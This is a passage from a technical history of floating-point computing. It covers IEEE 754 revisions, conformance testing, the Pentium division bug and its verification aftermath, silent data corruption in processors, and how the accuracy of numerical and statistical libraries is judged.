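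IEEE's stated aim is to let programs give identical results on all conforming systems, but only "together with language controls", meaning ways for the programmer to forbid such substitutions. Languages have been slow to provide them. Kahan complained in 1997 that compilers ignored many of the standard's features, so few programmers knew about them or asked for them. Almost thirty years later, *ISO/IEC 60559 Floating-Point Support Annex for C++* (Davidson, 2026) still has to propose that C++ adopt the standard's rules, although most C++ programs run on hardware that supports them.

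### Revisions

The 2008 revision added the fused multiply-add, decimal arithmetic and a 16-bit format. It also described operations in terms closer to programming languages than to circuits. Hough, who chaired the next revision, recalls that the biggest dispute ended with two rival decimal encodings. No user had asked for two, but the committee accepted both so that the rest of the standard could go ahead.

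The 2019 revision was meant to be minor but took 50 drafts. It replaced faulty definitions of the minimum and maximum, which could make the smallest of several values depend on the order of comparison if one of them was a NaN. It also introduced *augmented* operations, which return both the rounded result and the exact rounding error. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ this way gives two numbers, 10²⁰ and the stored value of 0.1, so the 0.1 is not lost to rounding. Programmers can use these operations to write sums that give bit-identical results in any order, although the standard only recommends that manufacturers provide them.

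Work on another revision of the standard began in 2025 and should finish in 2029, according to the WG14 CFP Study Group, which handles floating-point matters for the C language. One proposal under discussion would require correct rounding for elementary functions. The IEEE Microprocessor Standards Committee's *MSC Minutes 2025 01 14* (2025) record that IBM was claiming patent rights over decimal arithmetic, though it had not pressed such a claim during earlier revisions. In August 2026 the working group was still discussing rounding and the wording of the text, according to the CFP study group's *CFP Meeting* (2026).

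### Testing whether a machine conforms

The standard is voluntary, so buyers needed a way to check a manufacturer's claim to follow it. In 1983 Kahan wrote a test program called Paranoia, which others translated from BASIC into Pascal and C. It determines the properties of a machine's arithmetic from the results of calculations, so it doesn't require the machine's documentation.

The C version, Sumner and Gay (1985), *A C version of Kahan's Floating Point Test "Paranoia"*, first checks that 1 + 1 is 2 and 3 × 3 is 9. It then doubles a number W until adding 1 no longer raises it by exactly 1. In double precision this happens at 2⁵³. Next it tries adding 1, 2, 4 and so on to W until the result differs from W, and the size of that difference is the base. Here W + 1 rounds back to W but W + 2 does not, so the base is 2. The program then repeatedly multiplies by the base, starting from 1, and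 finds that the machine keeps 53 binary digits.

Paranoia uses the base and precision to construct calculations that would expose careless rounding. For instance, it checks that multiplying by 1 leaves a number unchanged and that 1/3, 3/9 and 9/27 are equal. It grades each problem as a failure, a serious defect, a defect or a flaw. Getting 1 + 1 wrong is a failure, while using a base other than 2 or 10 is normally only a flaw.

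Kohl (1994), in *Paranoia says i386 floating point support is (mostly) excellent*, reported a run of the Paranoia test program on a PC with an Intel 386-type processor. The program found no faults and rated the arithmetic "Excellent", apart from possible double rounding during gradual underflow. In other set-ups with the same type of processor, Paranoia reported failures when the compiler optimised the code. A Paranoia result therefore applies to the processor and compiler together.

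Even a clean result is limited evidence. When Paranoia reports that multiplication "appears to round correctly", the word "appears" is accurate, because the program tries only a small number of cases. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and Boldo and colleagues recommend testing them all. Two double-precision numbers can form about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. For operations with that many possible inputs, chip makers have come to rely on mathematical proof as well as tests.

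Chips for machine learning have brought back some of the old uncertainty. They often use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and Boldo and colleagues found that manufacturers frequently leave the arithmetic undocumented, so researchers again have to design tests to learn how a chip rounds. A separate IEEE group, P3109, is drafting a standard for these small formats and released version 4.0 of its *Interim Report on Binary Floating-point Formats for Machine Learning* in June 2026.

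## What did the Pentium division bug change?

The floating-point standard requires a processor doing division to return the exact quotient, correctly rounded. Intel's Pentium, which went on sale in 1993, broke this rule for a tiny share of inputs. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374, when the answer is about 1.33382. Six weeks after the fault reached the press, Intel offered to replace every affected chip. Chip makers then began to prove their arithmetic correct as well as test it.

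### Dividing with a lookup table

In long division, you choose a digit of the quotient, multiply the divisor by it, subtract the product and repeat with what remains. Choosing the digit is the hard part, since it isn't obvious whether 1,535 goes into 4,578 two or three times. Intel's previous processor, the 486, divided in binary and produced one bit of the quotient per step. To get two bits per step, the Pentium's designers adopted a base-4 method called SRT, named after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who devised it independently in the 1950s.

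SRT uses the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A negative digit can correct for a previous digit that was slightly too large. *Intel's $475 million error*, a study of the chip's circuits under a microscope, gives a decimal example in which 29 is written as 3 followed by −1, since 3 × 10 − 1 = 29. The chip therefore needs only rough values of the remainder and the divisor to look up each digit in a table. The Pentium's table had 2,048 cells, of which 1,066 held digits, according to *The Truth Behind the Pentium Bug* (Halfhill, 1995). The rest were for combinations that should never occur, and Intel filled them with 0.

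In *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, Edelman (1997) writes each step as

$$p_{k+1} = 4\,(p_k - q_k d)$$

where d is the divisor, p the remainder and q the digit from the table. The current digit and all later ones can contribute at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + …, which adds up to 8/3. So the remainder must never exceed 8/3 of the divisor. At many points two different digits would keep it within that limit, which has led people to think that SRT corrects its own mistakes. But if the table supplies a digit that breaks the limit, Edelman explains, the division never recovers.

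That happened with 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. The chip ignores powers of 2 while it divides, so it treats the two numbers as 1.000365 and 1.4999995. Their quotient is half the true one, and the last column doubles it:

| Step | Remainder | Digit from the table | Quotient so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000365 | 1 | 2.00000 |
| 2 | −1.998538 | −1 | 1.50000 |
| 3 | −1.994154 | −1 | 1.37500 |
| 4 | −1.976618 | −1 | 1.34375 |
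| 5 | −1.906473 | −1 | 1.33594 |
| 6 | −1.625895 | −1 | 1.33398 |
| 7 | −0.503580 | −1 | 1.33350 |
| 8 | 3.985678 | 2 | 1.33374 |
| 9 | 3.942715 | 0 (should be 2) | 1.33374 (should be 1.33380) |

If the chip had used a 2 at step 9, the quotient would have been 1.33382. It used a 0 instead, so it subtracted nothing and multiplied the remainder by 4, which gave 15.77. The circuit that holds the remainder only covers −8 to 8, so the value wrapped around to −0.23, as an old car's odometer returns to zero, and the chip continued as if there were almost nothing left to divide.

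### The missing entries

The remainder at step 9 belongs in the table cell for values between 3.875 and 4, one of five cells that should have held 2 but held 0. The remainder at step 8 belongs in the same cell. To save time, the chip estimates the remainder from its leading bits, and the estimate can fall one row too low in the table. The chip avoided an error at step 8 only because its estimate was one row too low and the cell there correctly held 2.

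Designers who use this shortcut have to lower some of the table's internal boundaries by one row, or 1/8. *Intel's $475 million error* concludes that Intel also lowered the top boundary, which should have stayed in place. For this divisor the boundary moved from 4 to 3.875, so the cell in between seemed unreachable and got a 0. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (1995) had suspected the same mistake from the pattern of wrong answers.

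Intel said the table was correct but a script had dropped five entries while copying it into the circuit. The microscope study found 16 entries missing along the top boundary, 11 of which don't affect any division. That pattern fits a wrong formula better than a copying error. Intel fixed the chip by filling every unused cell with 2, which also made the table's circuit about a third smaller.

Divisions almost never reach the five bad cells out of 2,048. Edelman shows that a division can enter a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, and only if the divisor has six 1s in a row at a particular place in its binary digits. Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed floating-point circuits at another company, worked out the Pentium's method from a list of failed divisions that users had posted online. In a newsgroup message, Coe (1994) identified the most dangerous divisors as numbers just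 below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27, or those numbers multiplied by a power of 2. Coe's model also predicted the failure of 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, whose divisor is one less than 3 × 2²⁰.

### How Nicely found it

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was counting prime numbers and adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. The work ran on several computers for years, so he built in checks, which he describes in *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011). The program recalculated published values, such as the number of primes below a given limit. It computed each reciprocal twice, once with the processor's floating-point unit and once with a separate routine that used integers and kept many more digits.

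In June 1994, three months after Nicely added a Pentium to the project, the count of primes below 20 trillion did not match the published value. He searched about 3,000 lines of code, found that the compiler was producing faulty instructions, and rewrote parts of the program. Then, in October, the Pentium's sum of reciprocals differed from a 486's by far more than rounding could explain. He repeatedly narrowed the range until he traced the difference to a single division, 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441.

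Nicely had computed each reciprocal twice, but this did not reveal the problem. The integer routine also relied slightly on the faulty unit, so the two sums on the Pentium differed by less than the expected rounding error. To expose the error, he needed a processor with a different divider. Babbage's comparison of two sets of clerks had the same weakness, because both sets could make the same mistake.

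He then ruled out other causes one at a time. The error appeared on a second Pentium with a different maker's circuit board, and in other programming languages. It did not appear on a 486 with the same type of internal connections. Finally he tried a Pentium on display in an office-supply shop, and it gave the wrong answer too. Intel's support staff had no explanation after six days, so on 30 October he emailed people who might have access to other Pentiums. Three days later an Intel manager told him that the company had already found the fault in its own tests and had samples of a corrected chip.

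### Once in 27,000 years or once in 24 days

Intel argued that an average spreadsheet user would meet the fault once in 27,000 years. IBM Research (1994) put it at once in 24 days, and IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers. Each estimate multiplies the chance that a division goes wrong by the number of divisions in a day:

| | Chance of an error per division | Divisions per day | Time between errors |
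|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 1 in 9 billion | 1,000 | 9 million days |
| IBM | 1 in 100 million | 4.2 million | 24 days |

(Nine million days is nearer 25,000 years than 27,000, but nothing in the dispute depends on the difference.)

The two companies agreed about which divisions fail but disagreed about how often they occur. Intel calculated its probability by assuming that every pattern of bits is equally likely. IBM replied that spreadsheets contain prices and percentages, and that simple calculations on these often produce risky divisors. For example, 4.1 − 1.1 should be 3, but binary arithmetic can't store 4.1 or 1.1 exactly, and the result is 2.9999999999999996. IBM's simulations of such calculations produced a risky divisor between once in 250 and once in 3,000 times. IBM settled on one in 1,000, and estimated that one numerator in 100,000 would trigger the error when the divisor was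 risky.

This accounts for a factor of 90 between the two estimates. The remaining factor of 4,200 comes from their assumptions about how much dividing people do. IBM assumed 15 minutes of recalculation a day at nearly 5,000 divisions a second. Gwennap, in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, calls this reasoning fallacious, because a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions when it recalculates. The fault is deterministic, so a division that came out right once will always come out right. Gwennap also noted that over 80% of errors would fall beyond the sixth digit, and that IBM sold a competing processor.

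Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, found much higher error rates than IBM did. He called numbers like 2.9999999999999996 "bruised integers". According to *Pentium Crosses the Great Divide*, in the magazine Dr. Dobb's, Pratt took every pair of integers from 1 to 1,000, subtracted a millionth from each number, and did the million divisions on a Pentium. It got 627 wrong. A Pentium could do two million divisions a second, so a program that did nothing else would make more than one error per millisecond. Fourteen of the errors were larger than one part in 100,000, and errors that large would occur about every 36 milliseconds.

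Real programs don't spend all their time dividing bruised integers, so Pratt also ran a less contrived experiment. It began with a store containing only the number 1. A program repeatedly picked numbers from the store, added, subtracted, multiplied or divided them at random, and put the results back. Pratt kept a second copy of the store, computed with a corrected division method, to see which numbers were wrong. About one division in 4 million failed, some 2,000 times Intel's rate. The errors also spread. After a long quiet period, a new failure combined with errors left over from an earlier one, and about 1,700 wrong numbers followed without any further division failing.

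In *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, from the Stanford News Service, Pratt said that Intel had assumed random data, while he and IBM had assumed random programs. Neither side had the operational profile, the distribution of divisions that people actually did. Intel tried to supply it by analysing 510 spreadsheets from its own departments, and said the results confirmed its estimate. Halfhill pointed out that an independent group would have to repeat this with spreadsheets from many companies, and thought the answer would come too late to interest anyone but historians and lawyers.

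The little evidence from actual use favours Intel. Millions of people had the chip, but *Intel's $475 million error* reports finding only one, Nicely, who noticed the fault in ordinary work. John Romero, a designer of the game *Quake*, later recalled that a colleague had traced a graphics glitch to the fault. However, users would have overlooked most errors because the wrong answers looked much like right ones.

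### The recall

At first Intel replaced chips only for customers who could persuade one of its engineers that they needed the accuracy. On 20 December 1994 it gave in and offered a replacement to anyone who asked. The following month it announced a charge of $475 million. In an article that went to press before the policy changed, Gwennap had expected the limited programme to cost less than $10 million.

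Nicely largely agreed with Intel about the risk to most users, so the size of the risk can't fully explain the anger. Ken Shoemaker, a Pentium engineer, suggested that the fault was too easy to reproduce. It was hard to tell people they would never see the error when anyone could type Coe's division into a spreadsheet, multiply the result by 3,145,727 and get 4,195,579, which is 256 too small.

Intel also handled the information differently from HP, whose card had listed the faulty inputs and let owners decide whether the fault mattered to them. Intel publicised an average probability of error and made that decision itself. Coe said he published his analysis because Intel did not seem to be "coming clean", and he wanted users to be able to judge their own risk. Andy Grove, Intel's chief executive, later admitted that the company had presumed to tell people what they should worry about.

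The cost also gave Intel a reason to make processors repairable. The Pentium's built-in instructions could not be changed after manufacture. Intel's next design, the Pentium Pro of 1995, could load small corrections each time the computer started. Intel had added this feature to help its engineers with testing, and after the recall it realized that the feature could also be used in customers' machines.

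### Why a trillion tests were not enough

Gwennap reports that Intel's estimate agreed with more than a trillion test cases. A trillion random divisions should produce about 110 errors, enough to confirm a rate of one in 9 billion. But the tests could not determine the error rate in a spreadsheet, because spreadsheets do not divide random numbers. A trillion is also small compared with the number of possible double-precision input pairs, about 2 × 10³¹ even ignoring signs and exponents.

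Random tests might well have caught the fault before the chip went on sale. Pratt calculated that a Pentium needs only about 75 minutes to do 9 billion divisions. But engineers do most of their checking before a chip exists, using simulations that run far more slowly, so they choose test cases that exercise every part of the design, including every entry in a table.

Pratt explains why this approach misses a fault like the Pentium's. No input can exercise a truly unreachable entry, so testers don't try to reach it. If the designers wrongly believe that an entry is unreachable, the testers skip it for the same reason. Random inputs are more likely to reach such an entry because nobody chose them based on that belief. Kahan wrote a test program that improved the odds further by concentrating on inputs near the table's boundaries.

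Pratt thought even less of proofs that people check by hand, which he said had "negative value". People often overlook errors in long arguments, but a designer who has proved on paper that a method works may see little reason to have a computer check the proof. Pratt believed this false confidence had made Intel's loss possible.

### Proving a divider correct

*Formal verification* means having a computer check a proof that a design meets its specification. Division suits this well because the floating-point standard supplies a specification that fits on one line. For all numbers p and d, with d not zero, and for every rounding rule m,

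$$\mathrm{divide}(p, d, m) = \mathrm{round}_m(p/d)$$

To prove this for an SRT divider, one first shows that if the remainder is at most 8/3 of the divisor in magnitude before a step, the table's digit keeps it within that limit after the step. Since the remainder starts within the limit, it stays there throughout every division. The second part of the proof shows that the digits then add up to the correctly rounded quotient. The proof covers all 10³¹ pairs without testing any of them. It would have failed on the Pentium's table, where a cell with a digit of 0 turns a remainder of 3.94 into 15.77, above the limit of 4. An engineer who wanted to leave that cell out would have had to prove that no division could reach it.

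AMD, Intel's main rival, took up this method in 1995 for its K5 processor. The K5 divided by running a short built-in program that started from a rough value in a table and refined it. J Moore and Matt Kaufmann, working with AMD's Tom Lynch, wrote a version of this program in ACL2, a programming language and proof-checking system, and proved that it returned the correctly rounded quotient. They assumed that the chip's adder and multiplier worked and that their version matched AMD's.

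For a later processor, the Athlon, AMD's David Russinoff relied less on the second assumption because he translated the engineers' own circuit description into ACL2. The description had already passed about 80 million floating-point test cases, but attempts to prove it correct exposed bugs, which AMD fixed before making the chip.

Intel's Itanium processors performed division with a sequence of simpler instructions, mainly the fused multiply-add. John Harrison, at Intel, used a proof checker called HOL Light to prove that Intel's recommended sequences gave correctly rounded quotients, assuming each instruction met its specification. HOL Light accepts a theorem only if a small core program can build it from a few basic rules of logic, so a mistake elsewhere in the software can't produce a false theorem. While working on the proof, Harrison found that one of the usual mathematical conditions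 was stricter than necessary, which allowed Intel to use faster sequences.

Other Intel engineers used mathematical proof to check the circuits of the Pentium 4. They found that its adder gave a wrong result for one combination of inputs, and that its multiplier could round wrongly when set to round up. Bob Bentley, who led the checking of the processor, thought either fault could have escaped all other tests and led to another recall.

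By 2008 Intel was checking the arithmetic units of its Core i7 processors mainly by formal proof, which had replaced much of the simulation. AMD, Arm and Intel now routinely use formal verification for arithmetic, alongside tests. They prove much less about the rest of a processor, partly because its specification takes thousands of pages, whereas an arithmetic operation can be specified in one line.

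A proof applies only to the description engineers give the proof checker. Under one explanation of the Pentium fault, Intel's formula for the table was wrong, and a proof about the table would have failed and exposed the error. Under the other, the table was right but a script corrupted the copy, so the same proof would have succeeded and Intel would have sold the same faulty chip. The proof has to cover the final circuit description to rule out both errors.

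### Chips that differ from their design

Even a proof about the final circuit description assumes that the factory builds the circuit as described. Some chips leave the factory with defects that its tests miss, and others develop them in use. The worst of these chips return wrong results with no sign of trouble, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a faulty processor core that returned 1 instead of 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁻³ (about 0.75). Errors of this kind gave files the wrong size during decompression, so data went missing.

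*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's data centres silently miscalculate. The rate ranges from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of machine, and newer generations are not clearly better. These figures are lower bounds because tests miss some faulty chips. Including chips with other kinds of failure, about 5,000 per million have defects that the factory tests missed, while the industry expects 500 or fewer. Meta's rate seems to be similar, at about one fault per thousand devices, according to software company ZenML's summary of an account by Meta (2025).

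If one processor in a thousand is faulty, the risk is small for the owner of one computer, but a company with a hundred thousand computers will almost certainly have some faulty ones. Mitra and colleagues found that a typical faulty processor produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 50 days. Faulty machine learning chips had a similar rate when running real training jobs. At these rates, a group of 10,000 chips would contain about ten faulty ones and produce a wrong output roughly every five days.

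Nicely could show that the Pentium was at fault because every Pentium made the same mistake every time. A defective chip may be the only one with its fault, and it may fail only at certain temperatures or voltages, so the same program on the same input can give different answers. Google sent selected faulty chips back to their makers, who could not reproduce any fault in 36% of them. Publishing a list of bad inputs, as HP did, would not help the owners of other chips.

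Operators therefore have to keep testing after installation. For one widely used type of Google server, tests before deployment caught only 12% of the defective machines. Later tests caught 29%, monitoring for suspicious events 49%, and checks in users' own software the remaining 10%.

The same problem affects the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train language models. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from a large training cluster at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Standard tests missed over 60% of defective devices, because many failed only on particular data. ByteDance now reruns the exact training job and data that led to a failure, and has dealt with 40 incidents this way.

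## How can a numerical library be trusted when its answers are approximate?

A numerical library is a collection of routines that programmers call from their own software to compute sines, solve equations and so on. Most of its answers are slightly wrong, even on a faultless processor. Engineers could prove a division circuit correct because each division has a single right result. But solving a system of a thousand equations takes over 600 million rounded operations, and no ordinary library guarantees that its final numbers will be the closest the computer can represent to the true solution. Library developers therefore need a different definition of a good answer.

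### The exact answer to a nearby problem

The usual definition comes from James Wilkinson, a mathematician at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In his 1970 Turing Award lecture, *Some Comments from a Numerical Analyst*, he recalled solving 18 equations on desk calculators in 1946 with Alan Turing and two other colleagues. They kept ten decimals, and Turing expected rounding errors to ruin the result. But when they put the solution back into the equations, the two sides agreed to about ten decimals. Later refinement showed that the solution itself had almost six correct figures.

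Wilkinson explained such results by asking which problem the computed answer solves exactly, rather than how far it is from the true answer. The *backward error* is the smallest change to the input that would make the computed answer exactly right. If this change is no bigger than the rounding needed to store the input, the algorithm has done about as well as anyone can expect. Cochran's error estimate for the HP-35's exponential key took the same approach.

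How far a small change in the input moves the answer depends on the problem. For a function f of one variable, a small relative change ε in x produces a relative change in the answer of about

$$\frac{f(x + \varepsilon x) - f(x)}{f(x)} \approx \frac{x f'(x)}{f(x)}\,\varepsilon$$

The size of the factor in front of ε is the *condition number*. For a cube root it is 1/3, so errors in the input shrink. For the natural logarithm of 1.0001 it is about 10,000. The *forward error*, meaning the relative error in the answer, then follows a simple rule:

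$$\text{forward error} \;\lesssim\; \text{condition number} \times \text{backward error}$$

The computed solution to Wilkinson's 18 equations had a backward error of around 10⁻¹⁰ and was accurate to nearly six figures, which suggests a condition number of roughly 10,000.

### Is the problem or the algorithm at fault?

Consider two equations:

$$x + y = 2 \qquad\qquad x + 1.0001y = 2.0001$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 0.0001y = 0.0001, so the solution is x = 1, y = 1. If the last number is changed to 2.0002, the subtraction leaves 0.0001y = 0.0002, and the solution becomes x = 0, y = 2. On a graph, the equations are two almost parallel lines, so a slight shift in one of them moves the crossing point a long way.

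For a system of equations, the condition number is the size of the coefficient matrix A multiplied by the size of its inverse. One common measure of size is to add up each row, ignoring signs, and take the largest total:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.0001 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 10001 & -10000 \\ -10000 & 10000 \end{pmatrix}$$

This gives 2.0001 × 20,001, or about 40,000. The right-hand side changed by one part in 20,000, so the rule allows the solution to change by up to 200%, and the solution changed by 100%.

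Suppose a library returned (0, 2) for the original equations. Substituting it back gives 2 and 2.0002 instead of 2 and 2.0001, which looks like a good fit. If the numbers are measurements that could be off by one in the fourth decimal place, (0, 2) is as defensible as (1, 1), and a better library would not settle which is right. The user needs better measurements or a different experiment. If the numbers are exact, a good double-precision library has a backward error of about 10⁻¹⁶, and multiplying that by 40,000 still leaves about 11 correct digits.

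An algorithm can also give a badly wrong answer to a well-conditioned problem. The equations 0.0001x + y = 1 and x + y = 2 have a condition number of only 4 and a solution very close to (1, 1). If a program working to three significant digits multiplies the first equation by 10,000 and subtracts it from the second, it gets −9,999y = −9,998 and rounds both numbers to −10,000. So y = 1, and the first equation then gives x = 0. These values don't satisfy the second equation, because x + y is 1 instead of 2. If the program swaps the two equations first, the same arithmetic gives x = 1, y = 1. Good libraries make such swaps automatically, a precaution called *pivoting*.

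MacKenzie recorded that when calculators disagreed about compound interest, some specialists blamed the problem rather than the calculators. The condition number, which measures how much a small change in the input can change the answer, lets us check that explanation. Here it is too small to explain the error in the answer (0, 1).

Wilkinson's guarantee does not cover every case, however. With the usual form of pivoting, his bound on the backward error includes a factor that can double with each additional equation, reaching about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 equations. Wilkinson constructed equations that reach this limit, but they hardly ever turn up in practice, so people trust the most common method of solving equations partly because of decades of experience.

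A small backward error is also little use to someone whose inputs are exact. The computer's answer of 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ would be exactly right if the first 10²⁰ were smaller by one part in 10²¹, but a user who meant both 10²⁰s exactly still needs the answer 0.1.

### The table-maker's dilemma

For a single sine or logarithm, a library can aim to return the correctly rounded result. It computes an approximation with some extra digits and then rounds it. If the true value is very close to a point where the rounding changes, the approximation may fall on the other side of that point and round to the wrong result. This problem is called the *table-maker's dilemma*.

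*MathBenchmark.jl* (Mikaitis, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a format with 8 significant bits. The true value of e to the power 1.46875 is about 4.343802. Rounding towards zero should give 4.34375, the next bfloat16 number below it. But an approximation of 4.3437, which is too low by about 0.0001, rounds to 4.3125 instead.

More digits would fix this case, but another input may need even more, and nobody can tell how many before doing the calculation. Boldo and colleagues cite a double-precision number whose logarithm has 65 zeros right after the 53 bits that the format can store. A library must compute well over twice as many bits as it returns to detect that the logarithm is slightly above the stored value.

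Abraham Ziv proposed a practical method for rounding results correctly in 1991. The library computes a quick approximation and a limit on its error. If every value within that limit rounds to the same number, the library returns that number. Otherwise it repeats the calculation with more precision. *Correctly Rounded Functions For Vector Applications* (Anderson, Cornea and colleagues, 2026) explains that early versions could be extremely slow for some inputs, because nobody knew how many repetitions they would need. Mathematicians removed this uncertainty by finding the hardest inputs for each function in advance, which shows how much precision is enough.

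In single precision, a computer can try every input. Double precision has up to 2⁶⁴ inputs, and large angles for sine, cosine and tangent were the last to be searched. Lefèvre, Ly and Zimmermann completed that search in 2026 in *Computing hard-to-round cases of sin, cos, tan in double precision*. They searched inputs in steps that were almost exact multiples of 2π. The sine barely changes from one such input to the next, so a cubic formula could approximate it with a few additions per input. The search takes less than two weeks per function on 16 large computers, and it found just over a million inputs whose sines are hard to round.

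The search also exposed mistakes in older lists. One tangent was missing, and another researcher had already found three missing sines, which Lefèvre and colleagues attribute to one of them having used the search program wrongly. They then ran the difficult inputs through libraries that claimed correct rounding. Libmcr failed 314 tests for sine, 232 for cosine and 810 for tangent. CORE-MATH passed every test, although its developers had written the code before anyone knew the hardest cases.

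*CORE-MATH*, a 2023 progress report, says the project's "secret goal" is for other libraries to copy its code. The code is hard to write and to check. According to *Ziv* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026), the code takes 161,000 lines to implement 193 functions, and developers often calculate the constants with separate programs that they don't publish.

Correct rounding gives users the same bits on every machine, but it also makes functions slower. Anderson and colleagues, who work at Intel, wrote correctly rounded functions that process many single-precision numbers at once. On an Intel server processor, these averaged 42% of the speed of less accurate versions. On a graphics card with slow double-precision arithmetic, the three functions they tried ran at about a fifth to a quarter of the usual speed.

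### Published tables of worst errors

Most libraries still make no such promise for most functions. Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, compare 13 libraries. They measure errors in *units in the last place*, the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers around the true result. A correctly rounded result is never off by more than 0.5 units. Their August 2025 edition includes these worst known errors in double precision:

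| Function | GNU | Intel | Apple | LLVM | Microsoft (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Exponential | 0.511 | 0.530 | 0.521 | 0.500 | 1.50 |
| Sine | 0.516 | 0.518 | 0.944 | 0.500 | 0.799 |
| Tangent | 0.619 | 0.550 | 3.53 | 0.500 | 1.32 |
| Cube root | 3.67 | 0.523 | 0.729 | 0.500 | 1.86 |
| Power, xʸ | 0.523 | 1.73 | 0.757 | infinite | 91.3 |
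| Bessel function J₀ | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.600 | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | – | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |

The floating-point standard requires correct rounding only for the first row. LLVM's infinite error comes from an input where it returned minus infinity instead of plus infinity.

These figures are the largest errors anyone has found, and the real maximums may be higher because Gladman and colleagues can't test every double-precision input. Their program divides the inputs into ranges, tests about a million random values in each, then keeps the ranges with the worst errors and divides those again. It also tests each library's worst inputs on the other libraries. For single-precision functions of one variable, they test every input, so those figures are true maximums.

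A large error in the table doesn't always mean a bad algorithm. The GNU library's worst error for J₀, a function used to describe vibrating drums, occurs near 2.4048, where the function crosses zero. The true value there is only about 10⁻¹⁶, so an error of about 10⁻¹⁷ is enough to produce the enormous figure in the table. Shifting the input by a tenth of its rounding error would change the result by that much. The cube root has a condition number of 1/3, so rounding in the input can't explain its error of 3.67 units, which comes from the library itself.

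According to the GNU C Library's *Errors in Math Functions*, the library's test suite reports an error only when it exceeds 9 units in the last place, or 16 for one unusual format.

Publishing the comparison seems to help. By August 2025, the GNU library had adopted CORE-MATH's code for about 30 single-precision functions. In February, Zimmermann (2026) announced in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* that Microsoft's new library had fixed several of the problems reported in the 2022 version. In August, Zimmermann added that GNU and LLVM had more correctly rounded functions, and that Intel now offered some as an option. For example, a programmer can call Intel's ordinary logarithm, `log`, or the correctly rounded `cr_log`.

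### Testing without knowing the exact answer

LAPACK, first released in 1992, is a library for solving systems of equations and related problems. MATLAB and Python's NumPy both rely on it. It comes with tests that users can run on their own computer and compiler. The tests generate many kinds of matrix, including some with columns of zeros, some with very large condition numbers and some with entries close to overflow.

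A test needs some way to decide whether an output is correct, which software engineers call a *test oracle*. LAPACK doesn't need a stored list of answers for this. For a computed solution x of the equations Ax = b, one test calculates

$$\frac{\lVert b - Ax \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert\,\epsilon}$$

where the double bars measure size and ε is the relative rounding error of the arithmetic. The top line is the amount by which the solution fails to satisfy the equations, so the ratio is roughly the backward error in units of rounding error. The program normally reports a failure at 30 or more. Another test starts from a known solution, constructs b from it, and divides the forward error by the condition number. A large error can therefore pass on a nearly unsolvable system but not on an easy one.

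Some LAPACK routines return error bounds and an estimate of the condition number along with the solution. A user can then see when a particular answer is doubtful, even if the library has passed its tests.

### Reference data for statistical software

Users of commercial statistics packages usually can't inspect the code, but they can test its output. In the late 1990s NIST began publishing its Statistical Reference Datasets, which anyone can run through a package to compare the output with certified results. For averages and linear regression, NIST calculated the results with 500 digits and published 15. Nonlinear regression, which fits curves by repeatedly improving a starting guess, is harder to certify. For those problems, NIST published 11 digits and confirmed them with at least two different programs.

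The economist B. D. McCullough turned these datasets into a test of commercial software. His score compares a package's result q with the certified value c:

$$\mathrm{LRE} = -\log_{10}\frac{|q - c|}{|c|}$$

LRE stands for log relative error, and it is roughly the number of correct digits.

One of the difficult datasets has 1,001 values. The first is 10,000,000.2, and the rest alternate between 10,000,000.1 and 10,000,000.3. The standard deviation is exactly 0.1. Many textbooks give a shortcut for its square, which requires only one pass through the data:

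$$s^2 = \frac{\sum x^2 - \left(\sum x\right)^2/n}{n - 1}$$

Here both terms in the numerator are about 10¹⁷, and their true difference is 10. Double-precision numbers of that size are 16 apart, so the computed difference can't be 10 and may even be negative. It is safer to calculate the mean first and then square each value's distance from it. The condition number of this problem is about 10⁸, so double precision should still deliver about eight correct digits, and if a package gets none right, the fault is in the package rather than the data.

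In 1999 McCullough published test results for three leading statistical packages, SAS, SPSS and S-Plus. He found weaknesses in all three random number generators, in S-Plus's correlations, and in SAS's and SPSS's routines for nonlinear regression and for comparing the means of several groups. SAS later published its own results on the NIST datasets, and so did Stata, another package.

Microsoft was slower to fix Excel. In 1999, McCullough and Berry Wilson judged Excel 97 unfit for statistical work, and in 2002 they reported that the next two versions had the same problems. Microsoft had tried to repair the generator of normally distributed random numbers and made it worse. Excel 2003 replaced the shortcut formula for standard deviations with the two-pass method, and Microsoft published an explanation of the change. Excel 2003 also introduced a random number generator that was supposed to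 return values between 0 and 1 but sometimes returned negative ones.

Microsoft fixed the bug that made Excel's random number generator return negative numbers. But in 2008 McCullough showed that the generator in Excel 2007 still did not implement the published algorithm Microsoft said it used, which takes only a few lines of code. That year, McCullough and David Heiser advised against using any statistical procedure in Excel until Microsoft documented that it was correct.

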